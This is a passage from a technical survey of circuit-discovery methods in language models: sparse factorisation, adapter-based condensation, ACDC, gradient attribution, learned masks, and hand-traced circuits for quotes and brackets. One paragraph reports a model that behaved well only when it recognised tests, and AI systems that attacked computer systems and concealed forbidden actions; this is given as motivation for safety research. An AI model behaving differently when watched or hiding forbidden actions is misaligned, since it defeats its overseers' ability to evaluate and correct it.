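The method minimises the average of ‖*hW* − *hAB*‖² over activations *h* from sample text, subject to a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B*. It improves *A* with *B* fixed, then *B* with *A* fixed, and repeats. The activations matter because the approximation can't be accurate everywhere. A version that used no text and matched *W* directly came closer to the original weights when three quarters of the entries had to be removed (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415), but it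 preserved the model's predictions less well.

A few thousand tokens of text were enough to closely approximate one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, whereas methods that train a replacement component needed about a million. At equal replacement quality, the circuits also had fewer edges than those of the trained alternatives. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced one matrix in each of several larger models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

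They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factors and compared the result with a model trained sparse from the start, with 26.77 million nonzero weights in these matrices in each model. Errors accumulated across the layers, and the factored model had a loss of 3.90. Adjusting its nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model trained sparse. The factoring and adjustment used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit barely reduced the score or improved it, while the factored model's circuits passed the ablation test.

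This is a strong result for training efficiency, but it only weakly tests weight-sparse training as Gao and colleagues practise it. About 32% of the weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues switched off the limit on activations. The token count also excludes the original training of GPT-2, which gave the factored model its abilities.

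Yan and colleagues show that two exact factorisations into dense matrices require more edges than their sparse one. This is partly a result of how the comparison is set up, because each unit in the dense factorisations has 3,840 edges, one for every input and output of the matrix.

### Retraining a model to use fewer edges

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applies the pressure to one behaviour at a time. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. The edges run between whole attention heads and MLPs. One round has four steps:

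1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the task.
2. Remove the weakest 30%, so that they carry the signal from a prompt with a different answer.
3. Train the adapter until the reduced model's output probabilities match those of the original model.
4. Accept the cut if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by no more than 5% on other text. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

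Training on the original model's probabilities instead of the correct answers makes it harder for the adapter to relearn the task by a new method. But this training constrains only the outputs, so the internal computation can still change.

Senthil Kumar ran this on four behaviours in eight models of up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one the best method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights rather than from a better search.

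Most of these circuits are necessary as a whole but contain many edges that are not individually necessary. Of the 19 circuits small enough to test exhaustively (at most 13 edges), 11 contained no smaller subset that still performed the task. In the most redundant circuit, 3 of the 12 edges were enough. In circuits with up to eight edges, removing any one edge typically lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. Across all sizes, the median share of edges with an effect this large was 2.5% to 15%, depending on the task. Removing a whole circuit had a much larger effect. On indirect object identification, it reduced accuracy from 99% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

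An edge that is necessary in the adapted model may not be necessary in the original. On indirect object identification, the GPT-2 circuit shrank to 24 heads, 17 of which were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It kept all three heads that mainly copy the name to the output but lost three of the eight that take over when those fail. Retraining can therefore remove some of the redundancy that a necessity test on the original model would need to detect. The adapted models gave the same answer as the originals on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but their perplexity on unseen text rose by about 9%.

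### Sparse weights without simpler circuits

An approach that takes less compute is to train a dense model normally, delete its least important weights and hope that its circuits become simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from models that classify photographs, then trained the models further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang extracted a circuit that reproduced the model's own decisions about that class, and compared circuits that did so equally well.

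| Measure | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit size, share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Modularity measures how cleanly the neurons divide into groups with few connections between them, relative to a network with the same weights placed at random. It nearly quadrupled, but the circuits did not shrink relative to the models. The circuits had about three times fewer weights in one case and nine times fewer in the other, but only because the models had that many fewer weights. The circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly.

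The circuits seem to have been sound. Zhang deleted 70% of the weights without further training, then restored only those in the dense model's circuit for one class. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes overall, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The deletion lowered accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit returned it to 92%.

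These findings don't contradict the 16-fold reduction in language models, since the pruned networks had learned their computations while dense and were never as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity only if sparsity is present during training, but did not test this by training a sparse vision transformer. Senthil Kumar's results fit this explanation, because there too circuits shrank much more when the weights could adapt to each cut. The vision study does establish that fewer edges are not enough to show a simpler computation, so comparisons between sparse and dense models should report nodes as well.

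### What weight-sparse models are for

Gao and colleagues accept that their method will not produce interpretable frontier models or fully explain existing ones. They propose two other uses. The first is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns of computation that recur across sizes. If dense models contain the same patterns, researchers will know what to look for in them. The second is to connect a sparse model to a frontier model with bridges and train the sparse model only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests.

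Both proposals assume that sparse and dense models work in similar ways, but the evidence for this is so far indirect. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and this similarity is about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds. This doesn't show that they share circuits, because two models can make similar errors for different reasons.

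Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives disappointing progress as one reason. Superposition remained unsolved, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one, prevented clean results from causal tests. Inherently interpretable models had advanced, but showed "no signs" of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. The team also saw new opportunities, because recent models show behaviour directly relevant to safety, and partial understanding can be enough to act on. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by changing the model's activations, misaligned behaviour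 appeared in about 8% of cases.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may no longer reveal what they are doing, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

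These reasons concern resources and urgency, and they don't settle whether a circuit in a small model can be fully understood. Google DeepMind still calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues instead that the field should continue and hold its explanations to increasingly strict tests. It concedes that researchers have little incentive to do so, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones, and urges the field to give rigour more credit.

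## Extracting the subgraph by greedy removal, gradient scores or learned masks

Even in a weight-sparse model, only a few of the remaining weights help to close a string, and a researcher still has to find them. Testing every subset of edges is infeasible beyond about 30 edges, so methods take one of three shortcuts. Greedy removal cuts edges one at a time and makes a cut permanent if it has little effect. Gradient scores use the network's gradients to estimate the effect of each possible cut, all at once. Learned masks replace each edge's on/off switch with a number that training can adjust.

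### Greedy removal

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It needs ordinary prompts and corrupted versions of them that should not elicit the behaviour. To remove an edge, it replaces the signal the edge carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt.

```
H = all edges of the model G
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
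    for each edge e that enters v:
        if D(G, H without e) - D(G, H) < τ:
            remove e from H
return H
```

*D* is the KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), averaged over prompts, where *p* and *q* are the output probabilities of the model and the subgraph. *D* is zero when *p* and *q* agree. The rule compares each cut with the current subgraph, not with the intact model, so earlier cuts influence later ones. The threshold τ limits how much any one cut can increase *D*, but not the total increase.

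In the hypothetical quote model with two routes, for example, the correct quotation mark has a probability of 0.982 with both routes on, 0.881 with one and 0.5 with none. Cutting one route raises the divergence from 0 to 0.073, and then cutting the other adds 0.530. Cutting the edge they share while both routes are on raises it from 0 to 0.603.

| Threshold τ | Route tried first | Edges kept | Task loss |
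|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | either | all five | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | B | shared edge and route A | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | A | shared edge and route B | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | either | shared edge only | 0.69 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the search removes whichever route it tests first, and the other then appears necessary. At 0.55, it keeps the shared edge but removes both routes, because neither removal has an effect larger than the threshold, and the resulting circuit performs at chance.

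Conmy and colleagues try removing edges at later layers before earlier ones, and at higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They report that the order changed the result in one experiment. Running the search in two opposite orders is a simple safeguard, since an edge that survives in only one run probably has a substitute. A single pass also does not retest the edges it keeps, so it does not guarantee that they are all necessary.

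The extracted subgraph also depends on how damage is measured. An early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference on the indirect-object task. During a single run, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Maximising the logit difference also discards heads that work against the right answer, because removing them raises the score. With KL divergence, the search recovered those heads, but only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues therefore recommend KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried.

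ACDC has to run the model on the dataset once per edge, so it is fast for a circuit with a dozen edges but slow for GPT-2 small, which has 32,000.

### Gradient scores

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, replaces those thousands of runs with three passes through the network. Let *x*ᵢ be the input to node *i*, which is the sum of the outputs *y*ⱼ of earlier nodes, and let *ỹ*ⱼ be the output of node *j* on the corrupted prompt. Ablating the edge from *j* to *i* changes *x*ᵢ by *ỹ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ. For a small change, the effect on any measure *F* is roughly the change in the input times the slope:

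*F*(ablated) − *F*(intact) ≈ (*ỹ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) · ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ.

A forward pass on the ordinary prompt gives every *y*ⱼ, and a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every *ỹ*ⱼ. One backward pass gives all the slopes. Each edge's score is a dot product of numbers already in memory, and the circuit consists of the *k* edges with the largest scores.

The estimate fails when the slope changes substantially away from the starting point. Suppose *F* is the task loss in the two-route model, and the heads pass on their signal linearly. With both routes on, the model is nearly certain of the answer, and the slope there is a loss increase of only 0.018 per unit decrease in Δ. Cutting one route lowers Δ by 2, so the estimated rise in loss is 0.036, but the true rise is 0.109. For the shared edge, the estimate is 0.072 and the true rise is 0.675.

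Attention has the same problem. If a head puts an attention weight of 0.99 on one token, the slope of that weight with respect to its score is only 0.99 × 0.01, even though a large change in the score could redirect the head's attention completely. If KL divergence is the measure, EAP gives no information, because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so every slope is zero.

EAP also scores each edge with all the others present. In the two-route model, the four edges of routes A and B have the same score. If the circuit is limited to three edges, it contains the shared edge and two of those four. Only two of the six possible pairs form a complete route, and with any other pair the circuit performs at chance.

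**Integrating along a path.** EAP-IG, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), uses an average slope. The letters stand for integrated gradients. The idea comes from the fundamental theorem of calculus: the change in a function along a line equals the integral of its slope along that line. EAP-IG moves the prompt's embeddings *e* towards the corrupted embeddings *ẽ* in *m* steps, computes the slopes at each step and averages them:

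score = (*ỹ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, evaluated at *e* + αₖ(*ẽ* − *e*),

where the αₖ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. In the two-route model, suppose the corrupted prompt contains no information about the type of quote, so that Δ falls from 4 to 0 along the path. Five steps, at Δ = 3.6, 2.8, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, give an average slope of 0.167. The estimate for the shared edge is then 4 × 0.167 = 0.67, almost exactly the true value.

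An edge on only one route, however, scores 0.33, three times the damage that cutting it would do. Both routes weaken together along the integration path, so EAP-IG assigns each one half the damage of losing both. This makes EAP-IG less likely than ACDC to overlook a redundant route, but a high score is not evidence that an edge is individually necessary. In a real network, the estimate is also inexact for the shared edge, because activations inside the model don't move in straight lines when the embeddings do.

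### Learned masks over edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a switch *z* between 0 and 1 and train the switches by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The input to node *i* becomes

*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*z*ⱼᵢ *y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) *ỹ*ⱼ].

Because each node now receives its own mixture, the nodes can no longer share one residual stream. The program stores every earlier output separately and sums them again at each node, which takes a lot of memory.

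Training has to push the switches towards 0 or 1, since an edge that is half on has no place in a circuit. At each step, the method draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for every switch and computes

*s* = σ(⅔ ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + ln α), *z* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and ln α is the number that training adjusts. Stretching *s* to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clipping the ends makes values of exactly 0 and exactly 1 common, while ln α still receives a gradient on other draws.

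The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus λ₁(*t* − *r*) + λ₂(*t* − *r*)², where *r* is the fraction of edges removed and *t* is the target fraction. The target rises during the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Training adjusts the switches to reduce the loss and λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, so the penalty grows if *r* is below *t*.

When only the edges had switches, runs stalled with too many edges remaining. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a switch for each node that can turn off all the edges leaving it. At the end of a run, a binary search finds the cutoff that leaves the desired number of edges, and every switch above the cutoff is set to 1.

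Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, mask individual weights inside the heads and MLPs as well as the edges between them. Their method, DiscoGP, minimises

*L*(faithful) + λ_c *L*(complete) + λ_s *L*(sparse).

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer. The second rewards the rest of the model for giving every possible answer the same probability once the circuit is removed. The third penalises the fraction of weights and edges kept. On the indirect-object task, the resulting circuit had 1.79% of the weights in GPT-2 small and 2.03% of the edges. It chose the right name every time, while the model without it was right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

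The second term in effect trains for group necessity, so a DiscoGP circuit should pass the group test. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a method that doesn't optimise for group necessity. The term does not train each individual edge to be necessary.

### The node masks of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues mask nodes because it is computationally simpler than masking edges. Their procedure has eight steps:

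1. Put a switch on every residual read, residual write and MLP neuron, and on every query, key and value channel. The reads come just after the normalisation at the start of an attention or MLP part, and the writes just before the output joins the stream. Each switch has the same setting for all prompts and all token positions.
2. Replace the value of any node that is off with its mean over the pretraining data.
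3. Give each node a parameter θ between −1 and 1. The node is on if θ is positive. Start the parameters at about 0.1 with a little noise, so that nearly every node begins on.
4. Run the masked model on 64 pairs of prompts and compute task loss + *c* × *k*, where *k* is the number of nodes that are on.
5. Adjust θ with AdamW and a steadily falling learning rate, and move any value outside the range back to −1 or 1. The switch is a Heaviside function, which jumps from 0 to 1 and has zero slope everywhere else, so the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid in its place.
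6. After training, search by bisection for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15.
7. Fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, using 16 steps of L-BFGS, a standard optimiser.
8. Repeat the procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of 8 parallel runs. CARBS, an automatic search program, chooses new settings in each round based on the results so far.

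The penalty *c* starts at around 0.0001, so removing a node improves the training objective if it raises the task loss by less than that. Step 6 is needed because the number of nodes at the end of training can differ substantially from the number that meets the target. The method's description says the learning rate has no warm-up, but the list of starting settings includes a warm-up over the first 5% of training.

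**The scale and shift.** Gao and colleagues added step 7 because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, though they say it is unclear whether the step is principled. It can make a large difference. For example, a circuit might score the double quote above the single quote by 3 on double-quoted strings and by 1 on single-quoted ones. It then always answers with a double quote, and its average loss is 0.68. Doubling the logits and then lowering the double quote's score by 4 changes the differences to 2 and −2. The circuit now always answers correctly, and its loss falls to 0.13, which meets the target.

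This example assumes that the shift can differ between the two answers, because a shift common to all tokens would not change the probabilities. The correction is fair because the circuit did contain the information about the quote type. But a loss of 0.15 after rescaling shows only that the circuit distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so a careful report should also give the loss without the two fitted numbers.

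**The search for settings.** Early rounds of step 8 generally gave poor circuits, but they improved dramatically towards the end. Circuit size therefore depends partly on how long the search ran. Comparing two models, or this method with another, is fair only if both receive similar tuning.

**Counting edges.** The loss has no term for edges, and the circuit keeps every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes. The edge count therefore depends on which nodes survive. If a neuron reads from three surviving channels but needs only two, the third connection still counts, as long as its channel is useful elsewhere.

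Some surviving nodes are unnecessary too. Gao and colleagues often had to remove them by hand, and they write that pruning edges directly would be better. They also regret giving queries and keys separate switches, because the two usually work in pairs and each pair then counts as two nodes. One improvement would be to run greedy removal on the few remaining edges, which would take little compute.

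### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

The early comparisons mostly used GPT-2 small and a few standard tasks, and are now mainly of historical interest. Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method recovered circuits found by hand. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every edge of the known circuit above all others and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. With KL divergence as the measure of damage, ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task, compared with 0.82 for a learned mask over nodes and 0.79 for gradient scores for nodes. When the methods optimised the task's own measure instead, ACDC fell to 0.59 and gradient scores did best, at 0.84.

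Circuits found by hand are an unreliable standard for judging extraction methods. The one for indirect objects has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues expect it to include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones. Compiled models avoid this problem. One Tracr model computes the proportion of x's, and another reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both with resample ablation, but with zero ablation it recovered the proportion circuit perfectly at any positive threshold.

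Bhaskar and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, and all runs used one H100 chip.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
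| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

With 400 examples instead of 200, ACDC took more than twice as long, at 11.3 hours. Edge Pruning took about the same time at every dataset size because the number of training steps was fixed. On this task, ACDC's circuit had 2.65 times as many edges as an Edge Pruning circuit with the same divergence. The gap was much smaller on a version of the task with a single template and on a task of choosing between "he" and "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or approximating their effects linearly, works well enough for simple tasks.

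Edge Pruning also recovered the circuits of both Tracr models exactly, using zero ablation. Early runs on the list-reversing model tended to prune too little or too much, which Bhaskar and colleagues solved by training for 6,000 steps. The other model needed only 720. The method can therefore find the right circuit, but a researcher without a known circuit to compare against would have a harder time knowing when the settings were right.

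Yu and colleagues reported that ACDC's indirect-object circuit chose the right name only 51.6% of the time, compared with 100% for DiscoGP's. They scored every circuit by setting the removed parts to zero, whereas ACDC had selected its edges using activations from corrupted prompts. This mismatch may explain part of the gap.

### Comparisons since 2025

Newer results confirm that gradient scores are fast but unreliable for small circuits. Gao and colleagues found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient score, at every target loss they tried. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The comparison may favour ACDC because its threshold set the circuit sizes, but that alone is unlikely to explain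 such a wide gap. Although EAP-IG averages slopes along a path, its circuits still need to be checked by ablation.

Gradient scores can still work on easy tasks. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on GPT-2 small, including edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradient scores. The EAP circuit for comparing years was right 97% of the time, but the EAP circuit for indirect objects never scored the correct name above the incorrect one.

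Their own method learns masks at several levels at once, from whole attention and MLP blocks to single neurons. If a block is off, everything inside it is off too. On the indirect-object task, it removed 74% of the units in the first layer of the MLPs and 60% of those in the second, and was right 95.8% of the time. Edge Pruning was right 95.2% of the time and removed none of these units, because it treats each MLP as a single node. Its output probabilities were also closer to the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47.

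| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks at several levels | 6 minutes | 6 GB |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33 GB |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 18 GB |

The times for EAP and Edge Pruning match those of Bhaskar and colleagues to the second, so Haider and colleagues may have copied them rather than measured them on the same machine. EAP's memory use also depends partly on how it was programmed, since this version loaded the whole dataset at once.

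Like the masks of Gao and colleagues, these masks don't show which surviving nodes exchange information. Haider and colleagues estimate the number of edges by assuming that every surviving node connects to every later one. When they applied edge pruning to the finished node circuits, they removed another 3.7 percentage points of the edges on the indirect-object task. Pruning nodes first also saved memory, because few edges were left to mask.

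**A small model of in-context recall.** Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, used Edge Pruning on a transformer with 2.4 million weights, closer in size to the models used for symbolic tasks in this field. Its input interleaves pieces of several sequences of vectors, each with its own rule and label. When a label reappears, the model has to resume that sequence. It needs the label to predict the first vector after it, but it can predict the second from the first and the earlier part of the sequence.

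The model outputs vectors rather than probabilities, so the researchers replaced the KL term with the squared prediction error. They set removed edges to zero and extracted one circuit for each prediction from the model's 32,936 edges.

| Part of the model | Edges | Error on first vector | Error on second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first vector | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
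| Circuit for the second vector | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The circuits have no edges in common, and each does badly on the other's prediction. Experiments without pruning also suggest that the predictions use separate mechanisms. When Daniels and colleagues gave the model the wrong label, its first prediction became much worse, but its later ones barely changed.

The pruning result alone would be weaker evidence. Each circuit has five times the full model's error on its own prediction, so it probably omits some of the computation. The pruning data contained only one arrangement of five sequences and were not fully divided into training and test sets. The pruned model also came from an earlier training run than the model used in the label experiments. Edge Pruning can keep different edges on different runs for the same task, so the lack of overlap alone does not prove that the mechanisms are separate.

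*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component, and the benchmark measures how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour at each size. The final score is the area under the curve of these measurements plotted against circuit size, so researchers can't raise a method's score by reporting only its best size. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark, and a public leaderboard records new submissions.

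*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two additions were particularly effective in a competition based on this benchmark: combining the scores of several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Both reduce noise, which suggests that noisy scores are a substantial source of error in existing methods. The ranking depends on sufficiency, so it gives little information about whether each edge is necessary.

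### Which method to use

The choice of method depends on the size of the model and on whether the question is about nodes, edges or single weights. The methods can also be combined. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using a fast gradient score to discard the least promising edges before training masks on the rest.

| Question | Model | Method | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
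| Which channels and neurons perform the task? | weight-sparse transformer | node masks of Gao and colleagues, then greedy removal of the surviving edges | the loss without the fitted scale and shift |
| Which edges between heads and MLPs matter? | a few layers and a few hundred examples | ACDC, in several orders and at several thresholds | edges that survive in only some of the runs |
| Which edges matter in a varied task with many examples? | GPT-2 small or larger, with enough memory | Edge Pruning | performance on new prompts |
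| Which weights inside the heads and MLPs matter? | GPT-2 small | DiscoGP | performance when the replacement is not zero |
| Which neurons matter in a dense model? | up to 8 billion weights on one 40 GB chip | node masks of Haider and colleagues | which of the surviving nodes are connected |
| Where should a closer search begin? | too large to test each edge | EAP-IG | the effect of actually ablating the top-ranked edges |

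## Circuits found for closing quotes, counting brackets and tracking variable types

A mask shows which nodes survive pruning, but not what they represent or how they combine to produce the answer. Gao and colleagues worked this out by hand for three tasks: closing a string, closing a nested list, and choosing an operation that suits a variable's type. According to OpenAI's guide to the released code, *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the quote circuit comes from a model with 118 million weights, including zeros, and the other two circuits come from a model with 475 million. The quote model is older, and its training method differed slightly from the published one.

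### Closing quotes

The quote circuit copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. On the prompt `print("hello`, it works as follows:

1. The embedding of `("` writes to one residual channel. In a single-quoted string, `('` would write to another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn these signals into two more useful ones. Residual channel 985 is positive for either opening token, so it marks the presence of a quote. Channel 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it encodes the type.
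3. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its key and channel 460 for its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to `hello`.
4. The head writes the type to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

Step 3 works on strings of very different lengths because the exponential in attention gives high scores much more weight than low ones. Suppose the opening quote has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. With 20 other tokens, the quote gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99%, of the attention. With 200, it still gets 94%. If the head had no key and attended to all tokens equally, the quote would get 5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

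The circuit's 12 nodes are the two neurons, the head's query, key and value channels, and seven reads and writes on five residual channels. Of the nine edges, six connect the neurons to residual channels, one enters the key, one enters the value and one leaves the value. The query needs no edge because its constant comes from a bias. The numbers in the published diagram are the ones to use for finding the circuit in the released model. The diagram numbers the neurons 2790 and 863. The main text calls 985 and 460 neurons, but in the diagram they are residual channels.

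The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could have traced the circuit without task data, by starting from a node with a clear meaning and following its weights. The other 32 edges could still give these components additional roles in other text.

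Gao and colleagues checked nodes such as the head's write to channel 83 on the full range of training data. This write was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clear. Such checks on the intact model matter because a node can play a different role once pruning has removed the parts of the model around it, as Drori (2026) found in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

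*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a similar circuit from a model about the size of GPT-2. Its three edges run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to a head in layer 7, and from the head to the logits. An exact-arithmetic checker covers all 1,280 prompts in the task. As in the sparse model, an early MLP builds the quote features and a later head copies the quote type. But each edge connects whole components, and a program, rather than learned queries and keys, determines where the head attends. The result supports the division of labour between MLP and head but provides no evidence about how a trained head finds the opening quote.

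### Counting nested lists

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Its circuit detects open brackets, averages them, and then compares the average with a threshold.

The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 sums these into a signal that is active at every open bracket.

**Averaging.** The head containing that value channel has a query close to zero and nearly the same key at every token, so it attends to all tokens equally. It therefore averages the open-bracket signal over the context so far and writes the result to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the nesting depth.

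A second head, in layer 4, uses the graded depth signal as its query and thresholds it to choose between two answers. Each head in this model has an attention sink, a learned number that enters the denominator of its attention weights and acts like an extra token with nothing to copy. When the query is small, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. A large query makes the real tokens outweigh the sink, so the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which raises the score of `]]`.

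No step in this description subtracts closing brackets, so the signal measures how common open brackets are in the context, which is related to nesting depth but not identical to it. The ideal construction for Dyck languages subtracts closing brackets and corrects for position.

The published diagram simplifies the circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges. The six channels in the main description have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without task data.

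Removing these parts required rescaling the values of two remaining nodes to compensate, which the pruning algorithm cannot do. The attention channels in layer 3 mostly amplify the depth signal, so a larger depth signal can replace them. The neurons in layer 7 convert channel 1079 into the final scores. Setting this MLP's output to zero raised the intact model's loss by 0.000269 per token, while replacing the MLP with a linear function raised it by only 0.000058. Most of what the MLP contributes there is therefore simple enough to replace by rescaling.

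Rescaling makes the diagram easier to understand but weakens the claim that four edges perform the task, because the original model does not have the adjusted values. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can also hide superposition by making several nodes with different roles look like copies of one node. They think the redundancy is harmless in this case. A study that uses rescaling should report the loss before and after each adjustment.

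### Errors that the bracket circuit predicts

An average over the context can misstate nesting depth, because extra open brackets raise it and extra tokens of any other kind lower it. A nested list with two open brackets among 5 tokens has an average of 2/5, or 0.4. If the list grows to 50 tokens and still has two open brackets, the average falls to 0.04, although the depth has not changed. A flat list with one open bracket among 5 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the circuit's estimate of depth is lower for the long nested list than for the short flat one.

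The effect on the second head depends on the threshold. For example, say each token's score is 30 times the average and the sink's score is 10. If there are *n* tokens, each with score *s*, real tokens receive a share *n*eˢ/(*n*eˢ + e¹⁰) of the attention.

| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention on real tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short flat list | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 8% | `]` |
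| short nested list | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 97% | `]]` |
| long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.7% | `]`, wrong |
| short flat list after a comment with three open brackets | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 99% | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues' model did make both errors. The misleading comment was similar to `# Don't get distracted: [`, and the nested lists had up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the intact model's probability of the right answer fell until `]` became more likely. This change closely tracked the value of channel 1249.

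The signal in channel 1249 declined more gently than in the example above, shrinking by at most a factor of about three over the whole range of list lengths. This would be expected if the prompt also contained other code, because those tokens would already have lowered the average for short lists.

These tests are stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the explanation predicted particular errors on new inputs and the model made them. The long-list test is especially informative because it used the intact model and measured the proposed cause along with the answer. If closing brackets really play no part, a comment full of properly closed pairs should also mislead the model, but Gao and colleagues do not report this test.

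Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not specific to sparse training. This is only weak evidence that those models also average open brackets, because long nested lists could be difficult for other reasons, such as being rare in the training data. To show that a dense model has the same mechanism, a researcher would have to find a depth signal in it that shrinks as lists get longer, and restore the right answer by increasing that signal.

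### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, the model has to track a variable's type. A function begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and `current` appears again several lines later. The correct continuation is `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

The model can't simply look back at the first `current`, because a token only receives information from earlier positions and the type comes after the name. The token `set()` has the opposite problem: its embedding contains the type but not the name of the variable. Gao and colleagues believe that the model solves this with two copying steps:

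1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`. That position now holds both the name and the type.
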